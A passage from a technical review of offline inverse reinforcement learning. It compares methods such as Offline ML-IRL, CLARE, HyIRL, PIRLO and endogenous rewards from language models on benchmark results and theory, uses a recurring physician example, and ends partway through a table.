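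Zeng and colleagues gave each method 5,000 expert demonstrations and no access to the simulator or its rewards. For the transition model, they used three kinds of D4RL data. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "replay" data from that agent's whole training history, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of partly and fully trained agents. Cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations. ValueDICE is an imitation method that matches how often the expert visits each state and action. The scores below are total rewards averaged over six random seeds.

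| Robot | Expert | Cloning | ValueDICE | Offline ML-IRL: medium / replay / medium-expert | CLARE: medium / replay / medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,512 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,453 / 3,046 / 3,347 | 3,015 / 2,888 / 3,350 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,175 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 7,641 / 9,237 / 11,231 | 841 / 437 / 623 |
| Walker | 5,384 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 3,989 / 3,995 / 4,201 | 237 / 292 / 960 |

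Offline ML-IRL had the best score in six of the nine comparisons. It came last on the hopper with medium data, 620 points behind ValueDICE, though scores there varied widely between seeds. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless say that it was close behind in the three comparisons it did not win. It did best with medium-expert data, as the theory predicts, because those data cover the states the expert visits, but on the walker it still reached only 78 per cent of the expert's score. Zeng and colleagues left IQ-Learn out of the table because its performance was unstable.

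CLARE's reported results are much better in its own paper. Yue and colleagues used only 10,000 recorded decisions per task and averaged the results over seven seeds. Either all the decisions came from the expert, or half came from a medium-skill agent or a completely random one.

| Robot | Expert data | Medium data | CLARE: all expert | CLARE: half medium | CLARE: half random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
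| Hopper | 3,603 | 1,423 | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,749 | 4,668 | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 |
| Walker | 5,010 | 3,496 | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,969 | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 |

CLARE beat cloning, IQ-Learn and three other methods in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the hopper with expert data only, where IQ-Learn scored 2,854. But when the data was half expert and half medium, CLARE scored within about 5 per cent of the medium agent on three of the four robots, despite the expert data. With larger datasets of the same mix, up to 100,000 decisions, it reached expert performance on every task.

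The two papers' results differ most on the half-cheetah. With half-medium data, CLARE scored 4,889 in its own paper's test and 841 in Zeng and colleagues' test. Zeng and colleagues suggest that when expert demonstrations are scarce, CLARE imitates the whole mixture of data. This is possible because its weighting rule shifts weight from uncertain expert decisions to other recorded decisions. However, a policy that imitated the medium agent would have scored about 4,700, so the score of 841 must have some other explanation, perhaps the settings Zeng and colleagues used.

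Those settings affect how well CLARE performs. In one experiment, it performed better as the threshold became stricter, but the effect varied between tasks, so Yue and colleagues treat the threshold as a parameter to tune. With a simulator, they can measure each policy's true score and choose the threshold that scores best. A clinic can't measure that score, for the same reason that it can't use cross-validation to choose β in DCPPO.

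A pessimistic planner alone is not enough. Yue and colleagues also tested a maximum-entropy method that used COMBO, an established pessimistic offline algorithm, as its planner. The method's scores ranged from −525 to 114 across the twelve settings.

Park's newer results are harder to compare. BiCQL-ML learned from one or ten expert trajectories on the same four robots, but Park reports the results as curves, without a table of scores. With one trajectory, it did better than cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on three robots, and slightly worse than ValueDICE on the half-cheetah. With ten, it matched or beat the others. Park evaluated each reward by training a new agent in the simulator, so the final policies were not learned offline. Park cites CLARE and Offline ML-IRL but uses neither as a baseline.

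### Pessimism when experiments are still possible

In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) instead use pessimism to reduce the number of attempts the learner needs. Their learner can still act in the environment, so the method does not solve the offline problem.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a tree in which the learner turns left or right at every step and the expert always turns left. If a candidate reward wrongly favours some other end point, the learner may have to search the whole tree to find it, and after 20 steps the tree has about a million end points. A pessimistic learner gives right turns a low value because the expert never took them, so it does not search those branches. Wu and colleagues argue that the pessimism must apply to action values, because if only the reward is pessimistic, an ordinary learner still has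 to follow each path to discover its low value.

The HyIRL framework trains a policy with an offline algorithm under the current reward, using expert data and all the data the learner has collected so far. It then runs the policy in the environment, adjusts the reward to separate the expert from the learner's past policies, and adds the new data. The next table gives the number of rounds needed to reach 90 per cent of the expert's score for five consecutive rounds, averaged over three or four seeds. The first row is a version without pessimism that also reuses expert data.

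| Learner inside the loop | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (no pessimism) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| Advantage-weighted actor-critic | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC (an ensemble method) | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Pessimism reduced the number of rounds in 14 of the 16 cases, and both exceptions were on the half-cheetah. Offline algorithms that learned quickly by themselves also tended to learn quickly inside the loop, with a correlation of 0.61 across the 16 combinations. In a maze with a four-legged robot, where exploration is hard, HyIRL with conservative Q-learning reached 97 per cent of expert performance, compared with 74 per cent for cloning and 21 per cent for the learner without pessimism.

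Continued access to the environment also helps the learner recover from mistakes. When the simulator replaced 1 per cent of the half-cheetah's actions with random ones, HyIRL reached 107 per cent of the expert's score and cloning reached 78 per cent. Access to the environment may also explain why a pessimistic planner in the loop worked here but failed in the offline test with COMBO, since HyIRL can try a policy that exploits a mistaken value estimate and add the poor result to its data.

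Wu and colleagues have not tested the method on real robots. They also warn that staying close to the expert may be the wrong strategy if the learner cannot act as the expert does, because the learner might need to reach the same goal in a different way. The same warning applies to a policy meant to outperform a physician.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

A high score for the final policy is weak evidence that the reward is right. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms produce good policies even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. Pessimism gives the policy a long-term incentive to stay where there are data. If the data come mostly from competent agents, a policy that stays there acts fairly well even if the reward is wrong.

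*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because its baselines include constant and random rewards. TROFI learns a reward from ranked trajectories, labels the data with it, and only then trains a cautious policy, so it applies caution at the same stage as DCPPO. The experimenters computed the rankings from the true rewards instead of collecting human judgements, which gives TROFI information that an analyst with only a record of choices would lack. The next table averages the paper's results over twelve D4RL datasets, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

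| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 82.7 |
| Reward learned by TROFI | 80.0 to 82.3 |
| No reward (cloning) | 48.5 |
| Constant reward | 36.4 |
| Random reward | 25.0 |

TROFI's range covers four versions, which rank between 5 and 100 per cent of the trajectories. The paper's main table shows TROFI beating the true reward overall, but that result uses the best version for each dataset. No single version beats the true reward on average across the twelve datasets.

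These averages show that the reward usually matters a great deal, but individual tasks vary. With expert data, a constant reward scored 95 on the hopper, compared with 110 for the true reward, and 11 on the half-cheetah, compared with 96. In a 3D game, where the data came from a soft actor-critic agent, a constant reward scored 33.1, cloning 33.8 and the true reward 34.4, so a new method could do well there with a reward that contained no information.

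Zeng and colleagues tested their recovered reward by using it to label a different dataset for the same robot and then training a pessimistic planner on the labeled data. The planner did about as well as it did with a reward learned directly from that dataset. The test had no constant-reward baseline, so it is hard to say how much the recovered reward contributed. CLARE's online test is more convincing because its agent had no recorded data to stay close to. In both tests the robot's physics stayed the same, so a reward distorted by potential shaping could have worked as well as the true one.

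## Returning all the rewards that the data allow

Many rewards explain the same choices, and each method described so far uses an anchor action, a formula or a penalty to select one of them. An analyst can instead compute the whole set of rewards that fit the data, called the feasible reward set, and choose among them later. Most research on this set assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally.

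### What exact optimality allows

A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. Zhao, Wang and Bai, in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, generate these rewards from two functions, following a result by Ng and Russell. Let V be any function of the state, and let A be any function of the state and action that is never negative. Without discounting, every choice of V and A gives a feasible reward:

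r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′) | s, a] − A(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s]

V is the expert's state value under this reward, and A(s, a) is the value she would lose by taking a. Under the softmax model, the reward was log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′) | s, a]. V is free in both formulas. The demonstrations determine log π(a | s), but A(s, a) can have any size if the expert never takes a in s.

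If the physician is assumed to be exactly optimal, the rewards that the data allow depend only on which actions she takes in each state, and no longer on how often she takes them. In the earlier example, she saw 40 patients with the same chart, raised the dose for 30 and kept it for 10. The softmax model put the difference in value between the two treatments at 1.10. Under exact optimality they must be equally good, because an optimal physician would never choose the worse one.

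This is a serious problem if the person follows the softmax model, because she eventually takes every action in every state. Once the data include all of these actions, A drops out of the formula and only the rewards V(s) − E[V(s′) | s, a] remain, under which every policy earns the same total. More data from such a person would therefore make the feasible set less informative.

The assumption also limits what a planner can do with the set. Since the expert is optimal under every feasible reward, no policy can score higher than hers on any of them in the same clinic. A planner can use the set to help explain her behaviour or predict what she would want under new conditions, but not to correct her mistakes, which DCPPO tries to do.

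### When parts of the problem never appear

Alberto Metelli and colleagues, who defined the feasible set explicitly in 2021, required the expert to be optimal in every state. They could check this because they could query a simulator in any state. An offline analyst can't check it for charts the physician never reaches, because the data contain no demonstrations for them.

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible total reward from the start, so it doesn't matter what she would do in charts she never reaches. But the analyst still has to know what follows a change of drug to establish that keeping the dose is at least as good, and the record may contain no examples of such a change.

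Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets. The smaller contains the rewards that are feasible under all transition probabilities consistent with the data, and the larger contains those that are feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and they prove that no tighter pair of sets can be learned from the data. Their method uses demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, and a second record of transitions, which other doctors may have produced. The second record must include the expert's own actions.

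Their algorithm IRLO computes both sets from the estimated transition probabilities, as if these were exact for every recorded action. PIRLO also considers all transition probabilities within a margin of the estimates. It keeps a reward in the smaller set only if the reward qualifies under all of them, and in the larger set if it qualifies under any. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smaller set therefore contains only feasible rewards and the larger set contains all of them, a property called inclusion monotonicity. PIRLO's pessimism shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one, whereas DCPPO's lowers action values.

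### An example with an untried drug

At the seventh visit, the physician always keeps the dose for patients with a certain chart, and no doctor in the record has changed the drug for them. The next chart is either good or bad. Suppose we know that a good chart at the last visit gives a reward of 1, a bad one gives 0, and keeping the dose gives no immediate reward. The only unknown is x, the immediate reward for changing the drug. Of 100 patients whose dose she kept, 80 had a good chart next.

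Let q be the true probability of a good chart after keeping the dose, and p the probability after changing the drug. Keeping the dose is optimal if q ≥ x + p, so the true feasible set is x ≤ q − p. The estimate of q from the record is about 0.8, but the record has no data on p. Suppose q can range from 0.7 to 0.9 within PIRLO's margin.

| | Certainly feasible | Possibly feasible |
|---|---|---|
| If q were known | x ≤ q − 1 | x ≤ q |
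| IRLO | x ≤ −0.2 | x ≤ 0.8 |
| PIRLO | x ≤ −0.3 | x ≤ 0.9 |

If q is really 0.75 and the new drug always works, x can be at most −0.25. IRLO would wrongly certify x = −0.22, even though changing the drug would then be worth 0.78 and keeping the dose only 0.75. PIRLO leaves x = −0.22 undecided.

The two sets also show which data would help. PIRLO leaves values of x between −0.3 and 0.9 undecided, a range of 1.2. Recording more patients whose dose stayed the same would narrow this range to 1.0 at best. The clinic needs records of patients who received the other drug to narrow it further. If those records showed that p = 0.5, and q were exactly 0.8, both limits would move to 0.3.

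Every certified value of x in the example is negative because the record contains only the expert's own actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in this case, every certified reward gives her action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. A physician might raise a dose despite the dizziness it causes, because it prevents strokes later. Her true reward is higher for keeping the dose at that visit, so the algorithm can never certify it. Lazzati and colleagues say that this restriction brings the method closer to behavioural cloning. The restriction disappears for any alternative whose consequences are known and differ from those of the expert's action.

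### How much data the two algorithms need

Let S be the number of charts possible at a visit, Z the number of combinations of visit, chart and treatment in the second record, and ρ the probability of the rarest combination that the expert herself uses. Let ε be the accepted error in the sets. It measures differences between rewards relative to the largest reward. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the trajectories needed to see every combination at least once, the bounds on the number of trajectories are

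IRLO: H³ZS / ε²

PIRLO: H³ZS / ε² + H⁶S / (ρε²)

With eight visits, 50 charts and three treatments, Z is at most 1,200. If the rarest combination has a probability of 1 per cent, PIRLO's bound is about 44 times IRLO's. In this analysis, the increase comes from requiring inclusion monotonicity, although Lazzati and colleagues have no lower bound to show that it is necessary. The number of expert demonstrations needed doesn't depend on ε, because the analyst only has to see what the expert does in each of her charts.

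### A penalty on the reward itself

Zhao and colleagues estimate the formula that generates the feasible rewards. For each V and A, their algorithm replaces E[V(s′) | s, a] with the average of V(s′) over the recorded next states and infers from the records which actions the expert takes. It then subtracts a penalty, the main part of which is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of V(s′) divided by the square root of the number of records for that state and action. With high probability, the estimated reward r̂ is then no higher than the true reward r for the same V and A.

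They measure the distance between r and r̂ by how differently the two rewards value a particular policy π:

d(r, r̂) = maxₕ E_π |Vₕ(s; r) − Vₕ(s; r̂)|

Here Vₕ is the state value of π under the reward written after the semicolon, and E_π averages over the states that π reaches. The distance between two rewards is therefore zero if they differ only in states π never reaches. The distance between the true formula and the estimated one is the largest distance between the rewards they give, over all choices of V and A.

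This distance and the penalty together give a guarantee for planning. Let π be optimal for r, let π̂ be optimal for r̂, let J(π; r) be the expected total reward of π under r, and suppose the distance is at most ε. Then

J(π; r) ≤ J(π; r̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂; r̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂; r) + ε

so π̂ loses at most ε. The last step needs r̂ to be no higher than r. Without the penalty, π̂ could exploit an overestimated reward.

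The number of trajectories needed is at most about H⁴SC* log N / ε², plus a term that matters less when ε is small. C* measures how poorly the record covers π, and log N, which measures how many functions V the analyst allows, is at most about S. If the record consists of complete expert trajectories and π is the expert's own policy, the bound improves to H³S log N / ε². Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. They also prove a lower bound of order H²SC* min(S, |A|) / ε². The two bounds match, up to factors of H, only when there are at least as many actions as states. With 50 charts and three treatments, they differ by a factor of about 17, not counting factors of H.

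This optimistic conclusion is consistent with the factor of e^H in DCPPO's guarantee. Zhao and colleagues show that the analyst can accurately compute the reward for any given V and A, but not which V and A describe the physician. The exponential factor arises because DCPPO estimates the size of her losses from how rarely she takes each action.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that both papers address the same offline setting, but Lazzati and colleagues criticise the other approach for requiring optimality in every state, which partial data cannot establish, and for using a penalty that can leave the expert only nearly optimal under the estimated rewards. PIRLO's certified rewards make the expert exactly optimal. A reward of zero everywhere also does this, so exact optimality alone is a weak reason to prefer a reward.

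### Linear constraints for demonstrations and comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, describe the feasible set with linear constraints. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of the expert's decisions in which she takes a in s. She is optimal under r if some function v satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′) | s, a] for every s and a

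(1 − γ) · E[v(s₁)] = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

The inequality makes v(s) at least as high as the best total achievable from s, and the equation requires the expert to achieve it. Both are linear in r and v, so standard software can search the set for a reward with some further property. In practice, the method estimates d from the record and allows a small gap in the equation.

Comparisons can be added to the same system as constraints. If a rater prefers one trajectory to another, the rejected trajectory's total reward can exceed the preferred one's by at most a chosen tolerance. This doesn't require the logistic model of how raters choose. Raters contradict themselves, and without the tolerance the constraints might leave only rewards that rate the trajectories equally.

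For demonstrations, Kim and colleagues bound how far the expert can be from optimal under any reward in the estimated set. The bound shrinks as √(S|A|/n), apart from an error due to trajectories of limited length. As stated in the preprint, the theorem is too broad. If the physician always keeps the dose, the estimated inequality for the untried drug reduces to 0 ≥ 0, so a reward of −1 for keeping the dose and 0 for changing the drug passes with only a small tolerance. Yet always changing the drug would earn more under that reward. The guarantee has to exclude policies that use actions the expert never took.

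For comparisons, they bound the probability that a new judgement contradicts the learned reward by more than the tolerance. With 1,000 comparisons and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4 per cent. The formula has no term for the number of rewards the analyst could choose from, so it is reliable only for a reward fixed before the analyst sees the comparisons. A reward with more free parameters than there are comparisons could fit every comparison and fail on new ones.

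### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume perfect behaviour. The analyst sets an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses, and the feasible set contains the rewards that respect all the limits. For the 40 patients, suppose this is the last visit and the physician loses at most 0.1 per decision on average. If raising the dose is better, she loses the difference in reward a quarter of the time, so the difference is at most 0.4. If keeping the dose is better, the difference is at most 0.13. The softmax estimate of 1.10 would require a limit of at least 0.27. The result therefore depends heavily on the limit, which the choices do not provide.

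Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of rewards that the data allow, but never enlarge it. The set certainly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on states and actions that the others never visited and her declared loss is small enough. Her demonstrations can be useful even if she is far from optimal overall.

In a test on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The true best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigned high rewards to the long routes that most demonstrators took out of ignorance. In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool, and a small language model learned from their examples to score answers. The model ranked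 a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy method.

Programs produced all these demonstrations. When people provide them, the limits are usually unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest tightening the limits gradually while checking performance on validation data, but performance is hard to check without recorded rewards.

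### Testing a proposed reward

An analyst may already have a candidate reward, a theory of what the expert wants, and need only check whether the data rule it out. PIRLO computes the highest and lowest value of each action under that reward, over all the transition probabilities it allows. It certifies the reward if, in every state the expert reaches, the lowest value of her action is at least the highest value of every alternative. It rejects the reward if the highest value of her action is below the lowest value of some alternative.

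Lazzati and colleagues tried this with ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. They reduced 25 measurements of the traffic to 80 states and tested three rewards. One penalised changing lanes, having a car in front and having a car in the lane to the right. PIRLO rejected this reward for four drivers and was inconclusive for the other six. It rejected the opposite reward, which favoured these three things, for all ten drivers.

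The third reward favoured whatever the driver did, and PIRLO certified it for all ten drivers. One would expect such a reward to pass, although it did so only because the experimenters had removed data that violated the method's assumptions. The rejections are more informative, but grouping the traffic into 80 states made the drivers look less consistent, so a driver might fail the test because two different situations ended up in the same state.

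### Planning with a set

A cautious planner could compare each policy with the expert's under every feasible reward and choose the one whose worst result is best. If conditions are unchanged, this is always the expert's own policy, because no other policy beats it under any feasible reward.

Planning for the worst case can still be too cautious when conditions change. In the untried drug example, suppose that q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, so x is at most 0.3. If the usual drug then becomes less effective and q falls to 0.3, changing the drug is better when x is above −0.2. But the physician's choices put no lower limit on x, so the cautious planner keeps the dose.

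A second demonstrator can supply the lower limit. If a colleague always changed the drug under the old conditions and lost at most 0.1 by doing so, x must be at least 0.2. Every reward in the set then favours changing the drug under the new conditions, by 0.4 to 0.5, so the planner can recommend the change without knowing x exactly.

### The cost of keeping the set

With 50 charts and three treatments, a linear program that uses the same reward at every visit has 200 variables and is easy to solve. PIRLO's test is also fast, taking time proportional to HS²|A| log S. But neither method can list every possible chart when each chart holds many detailed measurements. Lazzati and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. Kim and colleagues handle them by training neural networks with the constraints as penalties, but this produces a single reward instead of the full set.

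Someone still has to choose one reward from the set before acting, unless all the rewards lead to the same policy. In both of their papers, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline, such as a policy that acts at random. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose a central member of the set.

These rules can lead to different treatments. Without the colleague's demonstrations, and with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, x can be anywhere from −1 to 0.3. Maximising the separation from random treatment gives x = −1, which implies that the physician dislikes the other drug as much as the limits allow. Choosing the centre of the range gives x = −0.35. Both rewards fit her record perfectly, but if q falls to 0.1, the planner keeps the dose when x = −1 and changes the drug when x = −0.35.

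## Recovering a reward from a language model trained on human text

Written text is also a record of choices, because the writer picked each word from many that could have come next. A language model is a neural network trained on such text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This training is the same calculation as step one, and several papers since 2024 describe attempts to recover a reward from the trained model.

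### From logits to a token reward

The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state. A special end token ends the answer. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a decision process with known, deterministic transitions and a missing reward.

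At each position the network computes a logit f(s, a) for every token in its vocabulary, and training maximises the log-likelihood of the tokens that people wrote. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, therefore read the logits as action values. They assume that the writer gives full weight to the rest of the answer (γ = 1) and that the state value is the log-sum-exp of the logits. The Bellman equation then gives a reward for each token, which they call the endogenous reward:

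r(s, a) = f(s, a) − log Σ exp f(s′, a′), where s′ is s followed by a, and the sum is over all tokens a′

The second term is V(s′), and it is zero after the end token. To score an answer of H tokens, replace f(s, a) with log π(a | s) + V(s) and add up the rewards:

Σₕ [log π(aₕ | sₕ) + V(sₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁)] = log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

In an answer's total reward, every state value cancels except the first, V(prompt). V(prompt) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so the answer with the highest total reward is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

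This score favours short answers because each additional token can only lower the probability. DCPPO defines V as the average of the action values. Using this definition would remove much of the bias, because it adds the policy's entropy at each later position to the total, which exactly offsets the expected log-probability of the token there.

### Known transitions and unseen text

Adding a token to a text can lead to only one next state, whereas a clinic's record shows one of many charts that could have followed a treatment. The variance that causes double-sampling bias is therefore zero for text, and the analyst can compute a squared Bellman error exactly from a single transition. For the same reason, step two needs no regression. This applies only within one answer, because in a conversation the next state also includes the other person's reply, which is uncertain.

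Coverage is still a problem because hardly any of the about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token sequences from a 50,000-token vocabulary appear in the training text. Knowing which state follows a token doesn't tell the analyst how good that state is. To compute the reward of a token the writer rejected, the analyst usually needs the logits at a position that never occurred in training, and has to rely on the network to generalise.

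We can't tell from existing theory when this trust is justified. For answers of 200 tokens, the factor e^H |A| in DCPPO's guarantee exceeds 10⁹¹. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the probability of preferring one answer to another differs from the true probability by at most Hε/2, where ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability at any position. If a rare token has a true probability of one in a million and the model estimates it at one in 100,000, ε is at least 2.3, and the bound exceeds 1 even for a one-token answer.

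The theory behind the endogenous reward also assumes near-optimal demonstrations, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey. This assumption is plausible for answers that experts wrote for training, but much less so for general web text, whose writers have different aims and make mistakes.

### Logits are values only up to a shift

Adding a constant c to every logit at one position is potential shaping, so it changes neither the probabilities nor the training objective. But it raises V at that position by c, so the reward of the preceding token falls by c and the reward of the token written there rises by c.

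For example, suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" or "No", whose logits are 1 and 0, and then ends the answer with a full stop or an exclamation mark, whose logits are both 0. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to both punctuation logits after "Yes".

| Score | Original logits | Shifted logits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the token "Yes" | 0.31 | −1.69 |
| Reward of the token "No" | −0.69 | −0.69 |
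| Total for "Yes." | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total for "No." | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The totals stay the same and the two models generate identical text, but "Yes" changes from the better first token to the worse one. Shifting every log-sum-exp to zero would make each token's reward equal to its log-probability. Such shifts don't change how whole answers to the same prompt compare, but single-token scores have no meaning until something fixes the log-sum-exp levels. Scores for different prompts are not comparable either, because V(prompt) can shift too.

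*LC-ERD* (2026), a later paper that uses the endogenous reward to train models to reason, claims to prove that logits are identical to action values. It argues from the fact that next-token training and offline inverse reinforcement learning have the same set of optimal solutions. But that set contains every shifted version of the logits, so belonging to it doesn't make one version the writer's true values. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this problem, noting that a pre-trained model's logits can give an arbitrarily inaccurate state value even when the differences between tokens are right.

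The end token is a poor anchor action, even though nothing follows it. Giving it zero reward everywhere assumes that stopping mid-sentence is no worse than stopping after a sentence, but writers avoid stopping mid-sentence because an unfinished sentence is bad. With zero reward for stopping, V(s) would equal −log π(end | s). Mid-sentence, where the end token might have a probability of one in a million, V would be 13.8. After the sentence, where the probability might be one half, V would be 0.7. The full stop would therefore receive a reward of about 13, and the words before it comparatively little.

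### How well the endogenous reward works

Li, Xu and colleagues do not use the plain total in their experiments. They multiply the reward of the hth token by γ^(h−1), with γ = 0.95 in most tests, but each token's reward still subtracts the whole of V(s′). The state values no longer cancel, and the score includes the term

−(1 − γ) · [V(s₂) + γV(s₃) + γ²V(s₄) + …]

In a 100-token answer, the weights in this term add up to 0.99, so raising the logits by 2 at every position after the first would lower the answer's score by nearly 2 without changing the model's behaviour. Subtracting γV(s′) instead of V(s′) would restore the cancellation.

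Despite this, the scores were a good guide to the better of two answers in RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The endogenous reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The "verifier" in the table is the same model, asked to say yes or no to whether an answer is good. The other two rows are models trained specifically as reward models. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

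| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The lead over Skywork was only 0.1 points and came entirely from chat. In maths and code, the endogenous reward was only slightly better than chance. This test also used a different discount, 0.93, with a minimum weight of 0.03 for late tokens, so the choice of weights may have affected the ranking.

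A second experiment changed the instructions in the prompt. The score picked the preferred academic answer 77 per cent of the time with instructions for academic writing, but only 32 per cent of the time with instructions for literature and art. Li, Xu and colleagues see this as a useful ability to follow instructions. It also means that the model contains no single reward that describes what the people who wrote its training text wanted. The score reflects which answer is more likely to come from the kind of author the prompt suggests.

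They then used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, while a copy of the original model supplied the reward. The average score on five maths tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent, with gains of 1.4 to 10.7 points. They had proved that the loss of a policy trained this way grows at most linearly with H, while their bound for the original model grows with H². Since both are upper bounds, the comparison doesn't show that the trained policy is better, and the proof assumes the undiscounted reward.

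With γ = 0.95, the hundredth token has a weight of 0.006, so the reward in this experiment depended mostly on how a solution began and very little on whether its final answer was right. In the paper's example, the original model drifted into Python code and nonsense, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from staying on topic and finishing properly. A control with a random or constant reward, like those in the TROFI experiments, would have helped to separate this effect from better mathematics, but the paper reports a comparison only with the original model.

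### Training that fixes the levels

Wulfmeier and colleagues change the training instead of reinterpreting an ordinary model. Their version of IQ-Learn minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ · [log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

averaged over the human text. The expression in brackets is the reward, so λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards, and λ = 0 is ordinary training. As in the original IQ-Learn, the penalty fixes the levels by preferring small rewards, whatever the writers valued.

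The method made the models better at imitation. On English-to-German translation, Google's PaLM2 scored 32.3 with ordinary training on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. It scored 34.6 with the method, using the value of λ that did best on separate development data. On summaries and maths problems, the method also gave small gains in quality and more varied answers than ordinary training.

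These results come from fixed datasets, but Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested a version that adds text generated by the model during training. In the translation task, the best such version scored 34.5, so the generated text did not help. They explain the small difference with a toy problem. Generating its own data raised the learner's success rate by more than 11 per cent when it could go back after a mistake, but made little difference when it couldn't. A language model usually can't go back after writing a wrong token either. For the largest T5 model they tested, generating text also added 1.8 seconds per batch to the 1.4 seconds needed for the update.

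Generated text mattered more for the reward. With a version that used 10 per cent generated text, the rank correlation between an answer's total reward and standard quality scores was 0.64 for one set of summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths. For rewards from ordinary training, the correlations were −0.05, −0.05 and −0.02. These near-zero correlations may be weaker evidence against the endogenous reward than they seem, because they cover whole validation sets and so compare answers to different prompts. Ordinary training leaves V(prompt) arbitrary, which could hide a good ranking of the answers to each prompt.

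### Learning from the model's own answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, treat a whole answer, rather than each token, as one action. They assume that the writer maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, and they look for the reward that makes the human answers most likely. Each update raises the reward of a human answer and lowers the reward of an answer the current model generated for the same prompt. One of their algorithms trains a separate reward model, and the other expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities.

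They tested the second algorithm on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on demonstrations. Its average over six standard tests rose from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that they show to be a special case of theirs, reached 61.02. Their results ranged from 59.85 to 61.03 depending on how often the model generated new answers, so the advantage over SPIN is negligible.

Another of their experiments tests whole-answer scores more directly. They took pairs of answers that people had compared and trained only on the preferred ones. On the test set, the model given ordinary training assigned higher probability to the rejected answers, while both of their algorithms favoured the preferred ones. The undiscounted endogenous reward ranks answers by probability, so it would also have favoured the rejected answers. If the preferred answers were longer, the bias towards short answers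 could explain this. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, likewise accept that every language model defines a reward but, as their title suggests, doubt that it is a good one.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) return to rewarding single tokens. Each token's reward is its log-probability in the fully trained model minus its log-probability in a copy saved halfway through training. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither term, so the reward is well defined. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in the solution, the wrong digit received a low reward and the other tokens' rewards changed little.

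This score shows what the model learned in the second half of training, which may not match what the writers valued. Li, Vu and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy, but the proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards. Their proof that ordinary training is a form of IQ-Learn assumes no such penalty, so the error bound doesn't apply to rewards from ordinary training.

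They used the score to further train four models on the prompts from 100,000 demonstrations. On four tests of instruction following, they report consistent improvements over ordinary training. Many of the demonstrations came from other language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about human aims.

Most of these methods generate text at some stage and so are not strictly offline:

| Method | Generates new text during training? |
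|---|---|
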